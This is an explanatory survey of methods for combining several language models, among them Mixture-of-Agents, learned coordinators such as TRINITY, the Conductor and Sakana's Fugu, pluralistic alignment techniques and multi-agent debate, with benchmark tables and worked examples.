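The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 evaluator compares a system's responses to 805 instructions with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The score is the win rate, corrected for the evaluator's bias towards long responses. The three-layer system scored 65.1 per cent, against 57.5 for GPT-4o and 51.3 for WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest proposer, though all these models are now old.

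Wang and colleagues found that the same aggregator did clearly better when it wrote its own answer than when it picked one of the six. But the score depended heavily on which model was the aggregator. In the two-layer version with the same six proposers, it ranged from 41.5 per cent when dbrx-instruct wrote the final answer to 61.3 per cent when Qwen1.5-110B did. Three of the six aggregators scored below WizardLM alone, even though they were given WizardLM's answer.

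Wang and colleagues concluded that different models contribute more than repeated samples from one model, because six different proposers scored 61.3 per cent and six samples from a single proposer scored 56.7. The single proposer seems to have been Qwen1.5-110B, which also scored 56.7 in a separate table comparing models as proposers. In that table WizardLM scored 63.8, more than the six different proposers. These results suggest that the conclusion depended on which model supplied the samples.

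### Several samples from the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the single-model alternative. Its method, Self-MoA, keeps the synthesis prompt and the aggregator but takes all the proposals from the best available model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Self-MoA scored 65.7 per cent with six samples from WizardLM, while the mixed version scored 59.1 with one answer from each of six models. Both systems made seven model calls, so the difference doesn't come from extra calls.

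The researchers then used three small specialists: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for code and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six proposals, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. The table compares these with the specialist for each test:

| System | MMLU (general knowledge) | CRUX (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the specialist | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
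| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA with the specialist's samples | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Self-MoA, specialist also aggregates | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Every mixture did worse on code and mathematics than a single answer from the specialist. Self-MoA helped on the first two tests but barely helped on mathematics, where the general-purpose aggregator lost some of the specialist's knowledge.

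To separate the effects of quality and diversity, Li and colleagues varied the mixtures and the sampling temperature, which gave about 70 configurations for each test. They then fitted the equation

t = α · q + β · d + γ

Here t is the system's accuracy and q is the average accuracy of its proposers. The diversity d is the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers. For two answers it is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they have nothing in common and about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5. The researchers rescaled q and d so that one unit of each is one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients comparable:

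| Test | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive on all three tests, so diversity helps when quality stays the same. Quality matters more. On MATH, one standard deviation of extra quality goes with a gain of 4.7 points, and one of extra diversity with a gain of 2.8. Changing members to add one standard deviation of diversity is therefore worthwhile there only if it lowers quality by less than 0.60 standard deviations. The limit is 0.72 on MMLU and 0.31 on CRUX.

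These limits come from mixtures of three models with very unequal skills, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models. The Vendi score measures how much the text of the answers differs, not whether the models make different errors.

### When mixing still pays

Mixing should do best when the members have different strengths and nobody knows in advance which one a question needs. Li and colleagues created this situation by combining the three tests into one. Six samples from the best all-round model, DeepSeek-Coder, averaged 59.7 per cent. Only two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. When each question's source test was known and used to pick the right specialist, the score with the same aggregator was 62.7 per cent, about 3 points above DeepSeek-Coder's.

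Mixing can also help when models have similar ability. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66 per cent on MMLU. With Qwen as the aggregator, six Qwen samples scored 69.0, three from each model 70.7 and six Llama samples 71.3. The models' individual scores didn't indicate that Llama would be a much better proposer, but sampling from both still beat sampling only from Qwen. The highest score also used both models, since Qwen synthesised Llama's answers.

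In a further test, the researchers added answers from a second model to an aggregate of 30 Qwen samples. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, but adding DeepSeek-Coder, which scored 5 points lower than Qwen on this test, reduced it by more than 1.5 points. This agrees with Chen's finding that votes among models of similar accuracy beat votes among samples of the best one. A designer with graded questions should compare any mixture with repeated samples from its best member. Without graded questions, a mixture at least protects against relying on a weak model.

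### Two councils

Some general-use systems show users more of the members' work than Mixture-of-Agents does. In LLM Council, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, several models answer a question independently and then rank the anonymized answers. A chairman model writes the reply from the answers and rankings.

Hiding the names prevents a model from favouring a developer by name, but Goel and colleagues found that a model can still favour others that make similar mistakes. Averaging the rankings can also hide a split among the members. An answer that every member ranks second has the same average rank as one that half the members rank first and half rank third.

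Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, introduced Model Council in February 2026. Three models answer the same question, and a synthesiser combines their answers and shows where they agree and disagree. For the patient on warfarin, the synthesiser could report that all three models advise against ibuprofen but only one mentions that paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. Models from different companies often share errors, so readers may trust their agreement too much.

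No independent evaluation of either council seems to be available. A fair evaluation would compare the council with several samples from its best member, combined by the same chairman or synthesiser. For Model Council, it would also need to check whether the agreements and disagreements shown to the reader match what the models wrote.

### TRINITY

Choosing the right model for each question helped more than mixing, so a designer might train a coordinator to make that choice. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published two coordinators in December 2025. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the smaller one, which runs on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

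At each turn, the coordinator reads the question and everything the members have written so far. The system ignores any text that the coordinator writes and takes only its hidden state, the 1,024 numbers inside the model at the second-to-last token. A small added layer, the head, turns these into ten scores. Seven are for the models in the pool and three are for roles:

- A Thinker plans, divides the problem into parts or criticises a partial solution.
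- A Worker writes the derivation, code or result.
- A Verifier accepts the current solution or asks for a revision.

The chosen model receives a prompt for its role along with the conversation so far. The process ends when a Verifier accepts the solution or, in the main experiments, after five turns.

The head has about 10,000 weights, and training also adjusts a small number of values inside the coordinator. The only training signal is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. One such signal gives very little information about any single weight, so Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary method, sep-CMA-ES. Each round makes about 32 slightly altered copies of the trainable weights and has each copy coordinate 16 conversations. The next round starts from an average of the best copies, weighted towards those that scored higher. On MATH500, this method reached 88.0 per cent, compared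 with 78.6 for supervised training and 45.9 for REINFORCE, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The pool contained GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four weaker open-weight options. For most experiments, the researchers limited each answer to 4,096 tokens and set reasoning effort to the minimum. In the table, the systems restricted to one model still assign roles:

| System | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR |
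|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 61.5% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 only | 59.5% | 75.7% | 90.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 46.5% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 39.1% | 82.3% | 88.2% | 34.9% |
| TRINITY without roles | 58.3% | 82.0% | 91.6% | 36.2% |

TRINITY has the best average, although Gemini alone did better on RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions. The choices of model and role both contributed to the gain. Other baselines included several trained routers, Mixture-of-Agents, and single models that had five times the token limit or revised their answers over five turns. Mixture-of-Agents scored about 83 per cent on MATH500 but only 39 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

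The gains were smaller on tests that the coordinator had not trained on. TRINITY scored 50.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and the best single models scored 46.7, a difference of one problem out of 30. TRINITY tied with Claude on BigCodeBench. When Xu and colleagues removed the token limit on LiveCodeBench, TRINITY scored 86.2 per cent and GPT-5 alone 83.8, a difference of about four questions out of 175.

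### The Conductor

TRINITY can choose a model and a role, but it can't write instructions for a particular problem. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator that can, because it is a language model with 7 billion parameters. The Conductor reasons about the question and writes a complete plan as three lists of equal length. The lists give the subtasks, the member assigned to each one, and the earlier answers that member can see.

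In one example, the task is to write a program that counts certain parts of an array. The Conductor assigns model 2 to devise an efficient algorithm and model 0 to implement it in Python. Model 2 receives no earlier work, and model 0 receives model 2's answer. The same format can describe independent attempts followed by a comparison, or a chain of revisions. The output of the last step goes to the user.

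Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with GRPO on 960 problems. A plan gets a reward of 0 if a program can't read its lists, 0.5 if it runs but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is correct. If four plans for one problem get 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their average is 0.625, so training reinforces the two successful plans, slightly discourages the one with the wrong answer, and discourages the unreadable one most. If all four run but give wrong answers, they all get 0.5 and the Conductor learns nothing from that problem.

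The pool was the same as TRINITY's. With full reasoning budgets, the Conductor scored slightly higher than the best member on every test:

| Test | Conductor | Best single member |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.4% | 99.0% (GPT-5) |
| MMLU | 94.1% | 93.5% (GPT-5) |
| RLPR | 44.8% | 42.2% (GPT-5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.9% | 82.9% (GPT-5) |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3% | 90.8% (GPT-5) |
| BigCodeBench | 37.9% | 37.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
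| GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 84.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The comparison is strict because the researchers used the highest score they could find for each member, including scores from public leaderboards. All the gains are below 3 points.

The Conductor's lead over the best member was much larger when the members had less room to reason. In a restricted setting, where the single models' scores match those that Xu and colleagues obtained under the 4,096-token limit, the Conductor scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2025 and the best member scored 46.7. With full budgets, the lead fell from 20 points to 2.5. Dividing a problem among several calls gives the system more text to reason in, which probably accounts for part of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because on the four kinds of task used in training, the Conductor's plans averaged only three steps and still beat members that revised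 their own answers up to five times.

The instructions themselves seem to matter. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to use the same members in the same proportions as the larger one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to the larger model's better instructions. The Conductor also adjusted its plans to the task, typically using two steps for MMLU questions and three or four for programming problems.

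### Fugu

Sakana AI turned both methods into a commercial product, Fugu, in June 2026. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The faster one, also called Fugu, builds on TRINITY but drops the roles and picks one member for each input. Its training starts by running every member several times on questions with known answers. For each question, a member's target probability is proportional to exp(r̄/τ), where r̄ is its average score and τ is a constant. If three members average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the targets are 73, 27 and 0.2 per cent. Fugu therefore learns that the first two members are nearly interchangeable on that question, which a label naming only the best one would not show. Fugu then goes through evolutionary training on longer coding tasks.

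Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and writes plans of up to five steps. When members can see one another's actions, such as edits to files, the later members follow the direction set by the first and add little, a problem Fugu-Ultra's developers call orchestration collapse. To prevent this, Fugu-Ultra hides each member's actions from the others during a plan, except where the plan grants access. Members can see actions from earlier plans in the same conversation, which saves them from repeating work.

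The launch version's pool included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. These are some of the company's own results:

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| MRCRv2 (long documents) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 |

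Fugu-Ultra beat the best of these members on seven of the 11 tests, tied on one and did worse on three. Fugu scored 10 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, so always calling Claude would have worked better on that test. Most of the members' scores came from their developers, who may have used different test software, so small differences are hard to interpret.

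In another test, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had the lowest average error, 0.9774 against 0.9781 for the next best. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation across Fugu-Ultra's own three runs, which was 0.0019.

Independent evidence is scarce. According to a post on DEV Community (2026), nobody outside the company had rerun the tests by 22 June 2026. No solid replication seems to have followed. Build Fast with AI's *Fugu Ultra review* includes anecdotal reports from informal testers who waited about 30 minutes for some results and found the system less impressive than its scores suggested.

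The product has also changed since then. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* lists four versions and claims the best or joint-best score for the new Fugu-Ultra on five of eight tests, one of which is the company's own. The company doesn't tell users which models worked on a request or how Fugu coordinated them, so they can't check whether an answer drew on more than one model or whether the models disagreed.

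### What the coordinators learn to ignore

TRINITY, the Conductor and Fugu all learn from whether the final result is correct, and this can reduce the number of members they use. After training, TRINITY chose only three of its seven members for programming problems. The Conductor also came to rely mostly on the three strongest models. Nielsen and colleagues made it work well with weaker models by training it further on randomly chosen pools, but they still rewarded it for correct answers.

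Suppose the designers of the medical system train a Conductor on questions like the patient's, with "avoid ibuprofen" as the correct answer. A plan that consults only the accurate member earns 1. A plan that consults all three members and reports their different views on risk also earns 1 if the checking program finds the correct answer in the reply. It earns 0.5 if the reply presents two positions and the program can't match it to the answer key. Reporting a disagreement therefore never earns more than leaving it out, and sometimes earns less. If the cautious member seldom changes whether the final answer is correct, training gives the coordinator no incentive to keep calling it.

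The designers could add a reward for each distinct position the reply keeps. They would then have to decide which positions are worth keeping, and an answer key doesn't contain that information.

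## Combining perspectives on questions without a correct answer

No answer key can settle whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the full prognosis before telling the family, because that depends on people's values. If a system's members represent different values or communities, designers can't score their answers for accuracy, and the usual ways of combining answers stop working well.

Suppose 55 per cent of a population wants the patient to hear the prognosis first and 45 per cent wants the family to hear it first. A majority vote always gives the first view, so the minority's view never appears in an answer. Condorcet's theorem does not help, because adding voters only gives a more precise estimate of the majority's size. Averaging the two views can be worse, because a compromise such as telling the patient half the prognosis may suit nobody.

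Ordinary preference training has the same problem. Shapira, Xiong and Singh object in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that it usually fits one reward model to everyone's judgements, and that later training concentrates on the resulting majority compromise. The usual reward model sets the gap between two answers' scores to the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a model starts out giving both answers equally often and is then trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β, it gives A 70 per cent of the time at β = 1 but 99.98 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

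### Modular Pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make language models serve people whose values differ. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three modes of it, which Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024:

- Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
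- Steerable pluralism adopts one named view.
- Distributional pluralism gives answers in the same proportions as a population would.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) built one system for all three modes. It has six community models, each a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter trained on text from one community. The texts come from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each community model writes a comment on the question, and a larger model uses the comments in a way that depends on the mode:

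- For the range of views, the larger model reads all six comments and writes one answer that draws on them.
- For a named view, it picks the comment that best reflects that view and bases its answer on it.
- For a population's views, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer option. The system then averages the six sets of probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

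For example, suppose three communities make up 45, 35 and 20 per cent of a population, and their comments lead the larger model to give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. Weighted by population share, the average is 0.61. The larger model can be a commercial one with closed weights, but this last mode needs access to the model's probabilities.

The researchers tested six larger models against three baselines: the model alone, the model with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and a router that used only one community model. They used four datasets. Value Kaleidoscope lists the values relevant to everyday situations, OpinionQA contains US survey answers by social group, and GlobalOpinionQA contains survey answers by country. MoralChoice contains clear and ambiguous moral dilemmas.

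The table gives results for the instruction-tuned versions of two larger models, with LLaMA2-13B first and ChatGPT second in each cell. In the first test, each model judged whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. In the second, it predicted a social group's most common survey answer. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer probabilities and a country's survey results (0 is an exact match).

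| Method | Applying a value (accuracy) | Matching a social group (accuracy) | Matching a country (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.0% / 60.0% | 44.8% / 53.1% | 0.322 / 0.435 |
| Diversity instruction | 27.9% / 65.9% | 45.6% / 48.9% | 0.337 / 0.390 |
| Router | 35.0% / 45.5% | 40.3% / 46.0% | 0.352 / 0.418 |
| Modular Pluralism | 52.2% / 73.0% | 50.8% / 56.4% | 0.286 / 0.316 |

Modular Pluralism did best on all three tests, except that versions of the larger models without alignment training matched countries more closely, both with a distance of 0.274. On MoralChoice, models were supposed to be certain in clear cases and evenly split in ambiguous ones. Aligned models were too certain about the ambiguous dilemmas, while unaligned models were too uncertain about the clear ones. Adding the community models made the aligned models less certain and the unaligned models more certain.

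The researchers measured the range of views by counting how many of the listed values appeared in each answer, using a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. Modular Pluralism covered 27.8 per cent more values than the best baseline with one of the two language models and 50.3 per cent more with the other. These are relative gains, and ChatGPT's answers still covered only about 29 per cent of the values. Adding community models trained on the cultures of different continents raised this to 38 per cent.

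The final synthesized answer reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences had no basis in any comment. A community's views can therefore be missing from the answer even when the community has its own model.

### Later tests and successors

Modular Pluralism's advantage over a simple instruction did not hold for health questions. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination. Averaged over eight aligned models, answers covered 30.5 per cent of the relevant values with a diversity instruction, 26.1 per cent with no instruction and 20.1 per cent with Modular Pluralism. The instruction did better than Modular Pluralism on all eight models.

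The measure favours long answers because it checks each sentence separately, and ChatGPT averaged 11.6 sentences with the instruction but 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. Length may not be the whole explanation, since Modular Pluralism had no clear lead when people and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers either. Another possible reason, mentioned in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, is that long replies from ordinary aligned models already tend to include a few perspectives.

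Shetty and colleagues also measured the comments before synthesis. The six community models' comments together covered 47.8 per cent of the values, about twice as many as the best final answers. Six prompted personas on the same Mistral model covered 44.2 per cent, and ten covered 49.4 per cent. Training on community text therefore added little to coverage, and improving the synthesis would probably help more than training better community models. A better reason to train on a community's own words is to represent that community faithfully, which coverage doesn't measure.

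*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaced the community models with EthosAgents, six personas that a model invents for each situation. Each persona has a core value, an ethical framework and a role, such as a public health official concerned with collective wellbeing. On Modular Pluralism's own test with LLaMA2-13B, coverage rose from 22.2 to 30.0 per cent. But EthosAgents used DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than Mistral-7B, to write the personas, so the gain doesn't show that invented personas are better than trained communities. The paper also leaves out the diversity instruction as a baseline, although on the health questions that instruction had scored higher than EthosAgents on four of the seven models that both studies tested.

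A successor, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), trains one small model to present several views without community models. The aim is to avoid the complexity and delay of running several models.

In the steerable mode, a correct output is weak evidence that a model has adopted the requested values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with organisations' decision policies and found that, in one domain, models with similar output accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. A model can therefore give the expected answer for reasons the organisation would reject, and may not give the expected answer in the next case.

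### Three rules for choosing one answer

Sometimes a system has to give one answer to everybody. Suppose three groups score three possible replies about the dying patient from 0 to 10:

| Reply | Group 1 (50%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (20%) | Weighted sum | Square-root rule | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient everything at once | 9 | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 5.76 | 0 |
| Tell the patient with the family present | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 4 |
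| List the options and recommend none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rule picks a different reply. The weighted sum picks telling the patient everything, although group 3 gives that reply a zero. The worst-served rule picks the list of options, because no group scores it below 5. The square-root rule picks telling the patient with the family present. It takes the weighted average of the scores' square roots and squares the result, so telling the patient everything gets (0.5 · 3 + 0.3 · 3 + 0.2 · 0)², or 5.76. Raising a group's score from 0 to 1 adds 1 to its square root, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16, so the rule favours groups that are doing badly without ignoring the others.

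Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, express all three rules with one formula:

(Σ_i α_i · r_i^p)^(1/p)

Here r_i is the score from group or objective i, α_i is its weight, and p is at most 1. The weighted sum has p = 1 and the square-root rule has p = 0.5. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

All these rules assume that a score of 5 means the same thing to every group. If group 3 used a more generous scale and doubled its scores, the weighted sum would switch to telling the patient with the family present, by 7.3 to 7.2. If group 1 halved its scores, the worst-served rule would switch to the same answer. The worst-served rule also ignores the size of the groups, so one small group that dislikes nearly everything can decide every answer.

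### Protecting the worst-served objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply the worst-served rule while a model writes. They treat the choice of text as a game between the model's policy π, which tries to raise the combined score, and a set of weights w, which shifts towards whatever the policy serves worst:

max_π min_w λ · Σ_g w_g · V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

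V_g is the predicted final reward on objective g, π_ref is the original model, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A larger λ puts more weight on the worst-served objective, and a smaller one makes the weights more equal. The algorithm, RMOD, repeats these steps until the answer is complete:

1. The original model proposes several continuations, usually 16 blocks of 16 tokens each.
2. Trained value functions predict how an answer containing each block would eventually score on every objective.
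3. The algorithm starts with equal weights and adjusts them towards the combination that is worst for the policy.
4. It adds the block with the highest weighted score to the answer.

Suppose one block has predicted scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, the first block scores higher, 0.55 to 0.5. The worst-case weights put all the weight on harmlessness, so RMOD picks the second block.

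Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2B with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the original model's answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time and the same decoding method with equal weights won 57.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing among candidates rather than from the worst-case weights. RMOD took about ten times as long per token as the original model. A model trained on RMOD's answers won 57.9 per cent of the time and ran at the original model's speed.

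A further test used up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, as objectives. RMOD still outperformed equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew. None of the objectives represented a community.

### Nonlinear rules for several groups

Multiplying the members' probabilities gives the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards, but no such shortcut exists for the other rules. Xiong and Singh get around this by turning a nonlinear problem into a series of weighted sums. They first define a target set, which contains every combination of average rewards whose score under the chosen rule reaches a required level c. Their practical algorithm then repeats three steps:

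1. Combine the members' token probabilities using the current weights.
2. Estimate the average reward on each objective from sample answers.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set, and use the direction towards it to update the weights.

For example, suppose the target is at least 1 on both harmlessness and humour, and the current averages are 1.2 and 0.6. The nearest acceptable point is (1.2, 1), so the direction puts all the weight on humour. The algorithm averages the directions from all rounds so far, which keeps the weights from swinging back and forth.

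Groups can have different target sets, because one may care more about humour and another may insist on a minimum for everything. The consensus version aims for the region where all the sets overlap. If they don't all overlap, an alternative version minimises a combined measure of the distances to each set.

In tests on LLaMA2-7B with the square-root rule, the projection method came closer to the target than merged weights or ordinary multi-objective decoding in nine of ten settings. Those two methods used fixed weights and were not optimized for that target. In a stricter comparison with two simulated groups, the projection method came closer than a model trained directly on a worst-case reward in seven of ten settings, and it doesn't need retraining when a group changes its rule. However, the targets apply to rewards averaged over many prompts, so a group's target can be met even if the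 group gets very poor answers to the questions that matter most to it.

### Fitting the weights to a baseline

The weights can also come from data. In *MPF*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Multi-Perspective Fusion, which adjusts the mix of perspectives until the answers resemble a chosen baseline. They prompted Qwen-turbo to answer as an optimist, a realist, an empathetic observer, a cautious observer and a critic. They then used an optimiser to search for weights that made the combined sentiment of the answers (how positive or negative they were) match the baseline's. To answer a new question, the system either samples one perspective according to the weights or has a model merge several sampled answers.

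The test questions were about graduates of 30 universities. One baseline was meant to represent human resources professionals, but Guan and colleagues simulated it by prompting a model to favour highly ranked universities. On 40 new questions, the KL divergence from this baseline was 2.42 for the ordinary model, 0.18 with sampling and 0.13 with merging.

For each university, the sampling version gave at least 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single perspective, partly because the optimiser penalised using several. The method had learned which tone to use for each university, not how to mix them. It also reproduced the simulated recruiter's preference for prestigious universities, as Guan and colleagues intended, so closely matching a baseline is desirable only when the baseline's own preferences are desirable.

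### Who chooses the groups and the rule

Every method in this section leaves important decisions to its designers. Modular Pluralism's default communities were political and mostly American, and its improvement on GlobalOpinionQA was largest for the United States (25.8 per cent) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3 per cent). The paper argues that anyone can add a missing community without retraining the rest. Adding a model trained on African cultural texts reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent. The paper also acknowledges that a hateful fringe group could be added just as easily, so someone still has to decide which communities get a model.

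Shapira and colleagues offer several replies based on social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. One is to learn the weights from annotators. If they report which objective made them prefer an answer, a statistical model can estimate how much each objective matters to them. Another is to prepare a portfolio of policies, so that for any rule within a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. Decision-makers still have to choose, but their choice is better informed because they can compare actual policies instead of committing to a value of p in advance.

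A third approach does not need predefined groups. It learns a collection of reward models instead of one, and requires the collection to be pairwise calibrated. This means that for any two answers, the share of reward models that score one higher must equal the share of annotators who prefer it. If seven of ten annotators prefer answer A, 70 per cent of the reward models must score A higher. Developers can then train a separate policy on each reward model, and the system can sample among the policies or show several answers. Shapira and colleagues report that small collections can come close to calibration, even after extreme reward models are removed.

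Pairwise calibration answers the objection about groups better than the objection about power. Designers still choose the annotators, the prompts and the candidate answers, and removing extreme reward models may remove a minority's view. The method also can't identify communities from the totals alone. If half the annotators want the dying patient told first and half support assisted dying, the totals don't show whether these are the same people. A collection of reward models could match both totals and still contain combinations of views that nobody holds.

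## Debate among agents seeking the same answer

In multi-agent debate, the members all seek the same correct answer. They read one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote, whereas a vote or synthesis alone uses their original answers.

### The procedure and its cost

Most experiments follow the procedure that Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, with N members and T exchanges:

1. The N members answer the question independently.
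2. Each member receives the question and every member's latest answer, including its own, and writes a new answer.
3. The system repeats step 2 until it has run T exchanges.
4. A majority vote over the last answers decides the output.

In a revision prompt reproduced in *CortexDebate* (2025), a member receives the other members' answers as "additional information" and must give a new answer with an explanation. Some versions of debate stop early if all members agree. In a sparse version, each member reads only some of the other answers, while in a centralised version, one member merges everyone's answers after each exchange.

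Debate costs far more than voting because every member reads every answer again in each exchange. The members write N(T + 1) answers and read T · N² of them. With a question of 100 tokens and answers of 500, the totals are:

| | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 5 answers | 2,500 | 500 |
| Vote among 15 answers | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Debate with 5 members and 2 exchanges | 7,500 | 26,500 |

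Even if reading were free, the fair comparison for this debate would be a vote among 15 answers, not five.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, measured the cost on two commercial models. They compared a single answer, a vote among seven answers and a two-round debate among three members. The tests were MATH-500, a set of 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH, and GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems designed to detect memorisation. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of tokens per question:

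| Model and test | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, hardest MATH | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) |
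| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4% (300) | 94.8% (2,400) | 93.2% (5,900) |

Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote and scored higher in only one of the six comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini did better on the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which includes easier ones. Something other than reasoning, such as how the test extracted answers, may therefore have affected its scores.

### Why exchanging answers may not raise accuracy

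In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) explain these results with a model in which members count one another's answers. Each member's belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Its parameters act as pseudo-counts, as if the member had already seen that many votes for each answer. To respond, the member draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer from those probabilities, so its overall chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the pseudo-counts. After reading the other members' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's count for each member that gave it.

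Suppose five members each start with a pseudo-count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 against it, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. Each then reads five answers, its own among them. If c of them are correct, its belief in the correct answer becomes (3 + c)/10:

| Correct answers read | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
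| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average number of correct answers is 3, so the expected belief is (3 + 3)/10, or 0.6, the same as the starting belief. This holds for any starting belief p. If the pseudo-counts total A, the expected belief after reading N answers is (pA + pN)/(A + N), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. A single debate may move the belief towards the truth or away from it, but the average change across many debates is zero.

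The theorem requires each member's belief to equal the average belief of the members whose answers it reads. Identical copies that all read one another's answers meet this condition. If the other four answers were each right 80 per cent of the time, an average of 3.8 answers would be correct, and the weaker member's expected belief would rise to (3 + 3.8)/10, or 0.68. But the weaker member would also pull the stronger ones down. When members differ, Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the group's collective belief stays constant in expectation.

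The theorem covers only each member's belief, so the final vote can still get worse. In the example, a vote on the five initial answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one exchange, all five members hold the same updated belief, and a vote on their new answers is right 66.7 per cent of the time. The shared belief reflects any luck in the first answers, so the members' errors are less independent and voting cancels fewer of them.

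Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model. These are the average scores when every member read every answer:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 exchanges | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 exchanges | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 exchanges | 70.5% | 67.6% |

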